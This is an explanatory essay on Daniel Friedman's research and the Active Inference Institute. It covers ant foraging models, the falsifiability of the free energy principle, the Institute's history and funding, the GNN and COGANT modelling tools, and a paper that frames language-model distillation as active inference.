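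The model also has little to do with the species Friedman had studied. Harvester ants do not recruit one another to food with scent trails, and the simulated ants never touch antennae. The model can't be used to study the main question of the doctoral research, how many ants should go out on a dry day, because every simulated ant forages all the time and none loses water.

### One scent or two

Friedman's next ant model, published with Eric Saund in 2023, began with an experiment on real ants. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues had let big-headed ants, *Pheidole megacephala*, choose between branches of a Y-shaped maze that differed in their amount of food and history of scent. In 2009 they attributed the choices to two attractive pheromones, one for exploring and one for gathering food.

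Saund and Friedman showed that one pheromone could account for the main results. In their model, ants mark the ground while exploring, and mark it more heavily while returning with food. The model amplifies differences in concentration non-linearly, and an ant chooses between branches according to the absolute difference in perceived pheromone strength.

This removes one reason for believing that the ants use two pheromones, but it doesn't prove that they use only one. Researchers could now look for an experiment in which the two models predict different choices, or analyse the trails chemically. *Active Inferants* didn't compare its model with a competing explanation or with measurements, so we learn much less about real ants from its simulated ants' success in finding food.

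In the same year, Friedman, Friston and others applied the free energy principle to evolution in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*. They propose that an organism infers the state of its surroundings during its lifetime, while natural selection adjusts the generative model that its descendants inherit. Evolution then resembles choosing among statistical models by how well each explains the data, and a lineage's fitness depends on how its members fare over their whole lives.

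### Could the ants prove the theory wrong?

An ant that walks towards scent is minimising expected free energy if it prefers strong scent. So is an ant that walks away from scent if it prefers weak scent, or one that wanders if it has no preference. If a modeller can find preferences to fit whatever an ant does, the free energy principle alone predicts nothing about ants. This is the main objection to the principle, and it applies equally to brains and companies.

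In the 2018 interview, Fortier and Friedman asked Friston how he would answer critics who call such frameworks unfalsifiable. Friston agreed that no evidence could disprove the principle. He compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, which yields the path of a ball or a planet only once a physicist has specified the forces. Friston said researchers can test process theories, which are specific hypotheses about how a system conforms to the principle. One is predictive coding, in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. He thought the evidence already counted against some other process theories.

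In a reader comment on *AI and Agency*, a later Brains interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann cites the comparison with Hamilton's principle as a reason to reject the free energy principle as a scientific theory of mind. That goes too far, since physicists do very well with Hamilton's principle even though they can't test it in isolation. But if, as Friston replies, a failed process theory does not count against the free energy principle, a successful one can't count for it in the ordinary way either. Its value then depends on whether it leads researchers to better models than they would have written without it.

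With the preferences fixed, the ant model predicts how often an ant will choose the more strongly scented of two branches, and how long a colony will keep visiting an arm after the food has gone. An experimenter could measure both in a trail-laying species and show the model to be wrong. However, Friedman and colleagues did not estimate the preferences from real ants, and if someone adjusted them after each experiment to match the outcome, the original objection would apply in full.

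Even a good match would not favour active inference over its rivals, because the expected free energy reduces to a preference for scent. A programmer could write the same outbound rule in one line as a random walk weighted towards stronger scent. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2024) describes a similar overlap in models of animals that move in groups. Its surprise-minimising agents reproduce the social forces that older models assumed, though the framework gives meaning to weights that modellers used to choose ad hoc.

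To tell the theories apart, researchers would need a task where active inference and scent-following predict different behaviour, which unreliable scent could provide. Expected free energy would then include ambiguity, so an ant using active inference should sometimes accept a weaker scent to go where its observations will be more informative. A simple trail-follower would have no reason to do so. The 2021 ants could not show this behaviour because they sensed everything around them perfectly and looked only one step ahead.

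## Founding the Active Inference Institute, and Friedman's role today

In 2019, the year the doctorate ended, Friedman also began to work on how people collaborate when they seldom or never meet in person. Friedman co-founded Remotor, a small business that offered education, online event planning and consulting until 2023, and Complexity Adventures, a community for people learning to apply complexity science. Friedman also reports starting research with COGSEC, the Cognitive Security and Education Forum, in 2019. Cognitive security means protecting the reasoning of people and groups from manipulation and bad information. If a forged report persuades a team to make a bad decision, the team's cognitive security has failed, even though nobody broke into its computers.

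Friedman did much of this work with RJ Cordes, another COGSEC researcher. In 2020 they co-wrote six papers and a book on remote teams, *The Great Preset*. Two of the papers present "catechisms", fixed lists of questions for a team to work through. Later work dealt more with how the public decides what to believe. *TrustFinder* (2022), written with Scott David of the University of Washington, recommends a community-based system for finding trusted sources and evaluating claims. Friedman and Cordes also worked with Mridula Mascarenhas on how people use image memes to make sense of events. Most of these papers were posted on Zenodo, an open archive that does not peer-review submissions, but the meme research appeared in an information science journal in 2024.

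In another 2022 paper, Ronen Tamari, Friedman and others applied stigmergy to people reading online. A reader who attaches a note to a document leaves a trace that later readers can use, even if they never exchange messages.

### From Team Comm to a non-profit

The Institute grew out of the work on remote teams. The Active Inference Institute (2024) traces its history to a 2020 meeting of its co-founders, who called their group Team Comm. The group streamed its first discussion, on narrative as active inference, on 28 July 2020, and in September published *Active Inference & Behavior Engineering for Teams*, by Alex Vyatkin, Ivan Metelkin, Alexandra Mikhailova, Cordes and Friedman. Its members then discussed how to make active inference easier to learn and apply, and formed the Active Inference Lab, which began operating in 2021.

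Friedman's résumé dates the co-founding to 2021 in the list of jobs and to 2020 in the list of professional service. Either year is defensible, since the people came together and the livestreams began in 2020, and the Lab's regular activities began in 2021. The Institute's own documents also differ. Slides for its *Quarterly Roundtable #4 in 2022* (2022) date the Lab's start to late 2020, while its *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes 2026 as the sixth year of activities, which counts from 2021. The internship programme's start is also given as both October 2020, in the slides, and 2022, in the later history.

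In mid-2022 the Lab became the Active Inference Institute, a non-profit registered in Delaware. Its first board of directors had six members: Friedman, John Clippinger, Rafael Kaufmann, Dean Tickles, Bleu Knight and Mike Smith. The board first met on 9 December 2022 and planned to choose a president, vice-president, secretary and treasurer over the following weeks.

The Institute applied for federal tax exemption in 2023 and obtained it in 2024, with free help from the law firm Fried Frank. It is now a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US category for charities and educational bodies, so American donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In the application, the Institute stated its purpose as promoting "open science and integrative frameworks such as active inference". This wording allows work on other theories, though nearly all its programmes concern active inference.

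### Livestreams, textbooks and fellows

Livestreams were the Institute's first activity and remain its most visible one. By its own count, it broadcast 133 in 2020 and 2021 and 84 in 2022. Many are discussions of a single paper, often over several sessions, with an introductory video for viewers who lack the background. Others are interviews with guests or presentations of mathematics or software. Volunteers transcribe some recordings so people can search and cite them.

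Newcomers can study in a textbook group. The first group began in May 2022, soon after Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston published the first textbook on active inference, and worked through the book over several months. About 50 people had actively participated by the end of that year. Members who finished could help teach the next group, and by 2024 the Institute had run seven groups. In April 2026 it started a group on Sanjeev Namjoshi's newer textbook for engineers. It has also offered full courses, including Chris Fields's 2023 course on physics as information processing.

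Interns and fellows do longer projects. The Institute had 12 active interns in December 2022, ranging from school pupils to working professionals. The fellowship is for people who have published or presented on active inference, and five had joined by November 2024. One current fellow, Jean-François Cloutier, is building Lego robots whose "mind" is a changing population of small programs. A program survives only if it contributes to the robot's survival. A scientific advisory board, with 33 members in 2026, gives informal advice and mentors some trainees.

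The Institute also holds a free, mostly online Applied Active Inference Symposium each year. The announcement of the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium*, held in November 2025 on the theme of industry, listed Friston as keynote speaker and Friedman among the presenters. The Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) set the sixth for 12 and 13 November 2026 and called for presenters and sponsors.

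People can contribute without attending anything. The Institute describes its central method of engagement as "digital, stigmergic modifications" of its online environment. In practice, members add questions, definitions and project reports to shared documents, and others build on them. Since 2024, members have also stated goals for their projects and reported back through an open form. Much of the monthly newsletter comes from this form.

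The form is open to everyone, so the newsletter mixes work of very different standing. The June 2026 issue announced a *Nature Communications* paper by the self-driving car company Waymo on modelling how human drivers avoid collisions. The same issue announced a theory of perception that culminates in a "Will-Pacemaker singularity". Readers have to judge how well each project has been tested. This openness makes it harder for the Institute to promote both accessibility and rigour, as its mission requires.

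### Volunteers and money

The Institute ran without paid staff through at least 2024. *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem* (Aguirre, Boik and colleagues, 2023) describes a "minimal budget with volunteer-only staff" and states that the Institute's community engagement and output compare favourably with those of some well-funded think tanks. This is a self-assessment, since Friedman and the Institute itself are both co-authors. It also rests partly on the number of products, which reached the hundreds by 2023 if every livestream, paper, course and tool is counted. That count shows that volunteers were busy, but not how much anyone learned or whether researchers used the results.

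In 2024, donations began to cover some software costs, and the Institute applied for several grants. It still asks for donations in its newsletters. According to the Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026), it had just sent a letter of intent, an early step in a grant application, to the Dana Foundation, which funds neuroscience. The letter proposed a pilot project on analysing the stories that communities tell about themselves.

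The Institute has also raised money for individual projects. It announced in its *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that it was hosting a crowdfunding campaign. By June, Hongju Pae, a research fellow, reported that crowdfunding had brought in $20,000 for work on the conditions under which an artificial agent might have a subjective perspective. Pae had finished five papers, two of them accepted for publication. The sum is small by the standards of university research, but it shows that the Institute can now raise money for a particular researcher as well as for its own running costs.

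The Institute relies on volunteers, which affects what it can do. A livestream needs a few people for a few hours, and the textbook groups train their own helpers. Experiments like those on the harvester ants are harder to organise with volunteers because they need a laboratory, equipment and people who can spend whole seasons in the field. The Institute's research has been mostly theory, software and ways of organising knowledge.

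The Institute's stated ambition is much larger. Aguirre and colleagues hope that people will one day use the term "active inference" as widely as "machine learning", because it has proved useful in many fields. Waymo's paper is a sign of industry interest, though it came from Waymo's researchers, not an Institute programme.

### President, director and officer

Friedman has held a leading position throughout. The 2026 board has ten members, and only Friedman and Knight remain from the original six. Two officers, "Alexandra & Daniel", signed the Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) and the June issue. Alexandra is presumably Mikhailova, who co-wrote the September 2020 paper.

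The newsletters do not specify which office each of them holds. Friedman's own biography, current as of 2026, gives the title of president. So does *Daniel Friedman*, a speaker profile on the website of KuppingerCole, an analyst firm that covers digital identity and cybersecurity, though the profile is in the first person and so is also Friedman's account. The board sets strategy and chooses and oversees the officers. Friedman is therefore both an officer and a member of the board that oversees the officers, which is common in small non-profits.

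Friedman also does research at the Institute. One knowledge engineering project organises the literature on active inference. It grew out of earlier work with Cordes and Knight, who helped catalogue open-access papers on active inference and the free energy principle and link each one to terms in a shared vocabulary, the Active Inference Ontology. The ontology gives definitions, translations and examples, so that a psychologist and a roboticist can check whether they mean the same thing by "state" or "action".

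### Writing a model down as text

Even with a shared vocabulary, models can be hard to compare. Someone who wants to reuse a published active inference model may have to piece it together from equations in the paper, a diagram and a separate program. If these disagree, the reader has to guess which is right. Friedman's complaint that each group simulating ant colonies starts over with a new design also applies to active inference models.

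Jakub Smékal and Friedman proposed a remedy in *Generalized Notation Notation for Active Inference Models* (2023). Generalized Notation Notation, or GNN, is a text format that lists a model's variables, their sizes, the links between them and their starting values. For the made-up ant that smells a scent and infers whether food lies to its left or right, a GNN file would list a hidden state and an observation with two values each, starting probabilities of 0.5 each, and a table with the probability of the scent in each state, 0.8 and 0.2. It would also record that the observation depends on the hidden state. A person can read the file, and software can use it to draw the model's diagram or build a program that runs the model.

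GNN is a proposed standard, so its value depends on whether other modellers adopt it and find that it saves them work or prevents mistakes. The simpler alternative is to share code. Many researchers already build their models with pymdp, a Python library for active inference whose version 1.0.0 Conor Heins announced in the Active Inference Institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Such code is also text, and researchers can run it. Any advantage of GNN would have to come from describing models written for different libraries, or from checking that a paper, its diagram and its code agree.

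In June 2026, Friedman released COGANT, a tool that produces GNN files from existing software. It starts with facts about a program, such as which function changes which variable, and applies 22 rules to them repeatedly until the rules yield nothing new. For example, in a program that controls a heater, rules of this kind might label the thermometer reading an observation and the command to the heater an action. COGANT records the source of each result and the level of confidence in its label, so that a person can review it. The same program always produces the same description.

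COGANT can also work backwards and build a runnable Python package from a GNN description. Friedman tests the tool by having it translate a program into GNN, generate new code from that description, and translate the new code into GNN again. If the two descriptions differ, the tool has lost or altered something.

The test can reveal errors, but passing it does not show that the description is good. Suppose a rule wrongly labels the heater program's log file as a hidden state. If the generated code keeps the log file and the rule repeats the mistake, the two descriptions will match. A round trip also cannot show whether it helps to treat an ordinary program as an agent with beliefs and preferences. One way to find out would be to give programmers the GNN description of an unfamiliar program and see whether they understand the program faster or find more of its faults.

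Another of Friedman's papers from June 2026, *Active Inference Multi-Track Exemplar*, is about method. It uses toy models, including an agent in a T-shaped maze like the one in the ant simulation. Software inserts every number in the text directly from the output of the calculations. This prevents copying errors and outdated results, but a number can still come from a poor model. The software also runs 25 negative controls, which are cases that its checks should reject. Friedman presents the paper as a contribution to reproducibility and claims no new finding about behaviour.

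### One language model learning from another

A third paper from June 2026, *On-Policy Distillation as Active Inference in Finite Variational Models*, applies the framework to the training of language models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text, and the developer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) closer to the teacher's.

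A common measure of the gap is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If S(a) and T(a) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token a, the loss is

L = KL[S || T] = sum over a of S(a)·ln[S(a)/T(a)]

Variational free energy contains a divergence of the same form. Friedman puts the student's probabilities in the place of the agent's belief and the teacher's in the place of the posterior. Then

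F = L − ln p(o)

The last term, the surprise, does not depend on the student. Any change to the student therefore changes F and L by the same amount, so the same student minimises both.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. This equals the excess free energy of the ant that smelled the scent and kept its even belief, because the calculation is the same. If the student changes its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to zero.

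Many older forms of distillation make the comparison in the other direction, weighting the gap by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, which gives 0.193 in this example. That loss also falls to zero when the two models agree, but it is not a free energy with the student as the belief. When the student is too small to copy the teacher fully, the older loss pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, while the loss weighted by the student's probabilities lets it settle on some of the teacher's likely answers and neglect others.

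The correspondence holds for complete texts as well as for single tokens, provided that the training is on-policy, meaning that the student generates the texts. By the chain rule of probability, the reverse divergence between the two models over whole texts equals the sum of the losses at each token, averaged over texts that the student generates. If the teacher generated the texts, the averaged sum would generally differ.

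The evidence for the claim is mathematical. According to the Active Inference Institute's summary of the paper, Friedman supports the formal argument with deterministic computed examples and separates the exact results from their interpretation. The equation is correct but not specific to active inference, because any method that fits one distribution to a fixed target by reducing the reverse divergence has the same form.

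The analogy is weaker in two places. In distillation, the developer has the teacher's probabilities for the next token and can calculate the gap directly, which an active inference agent usually cannot do. And the student's words affect what it sees next, as an agent's actions do, but the student doesn't choose them by expected free energy, which would favour informative text.

That second difference suggests an experiment. A developer could have the student write the passages it predicts will be most informative about the teacher, then compare that student with one trained in the usual way on the same amount of text. If the first student learned faster, active inference would have contributed a better training method as well as a new description of an existing one.
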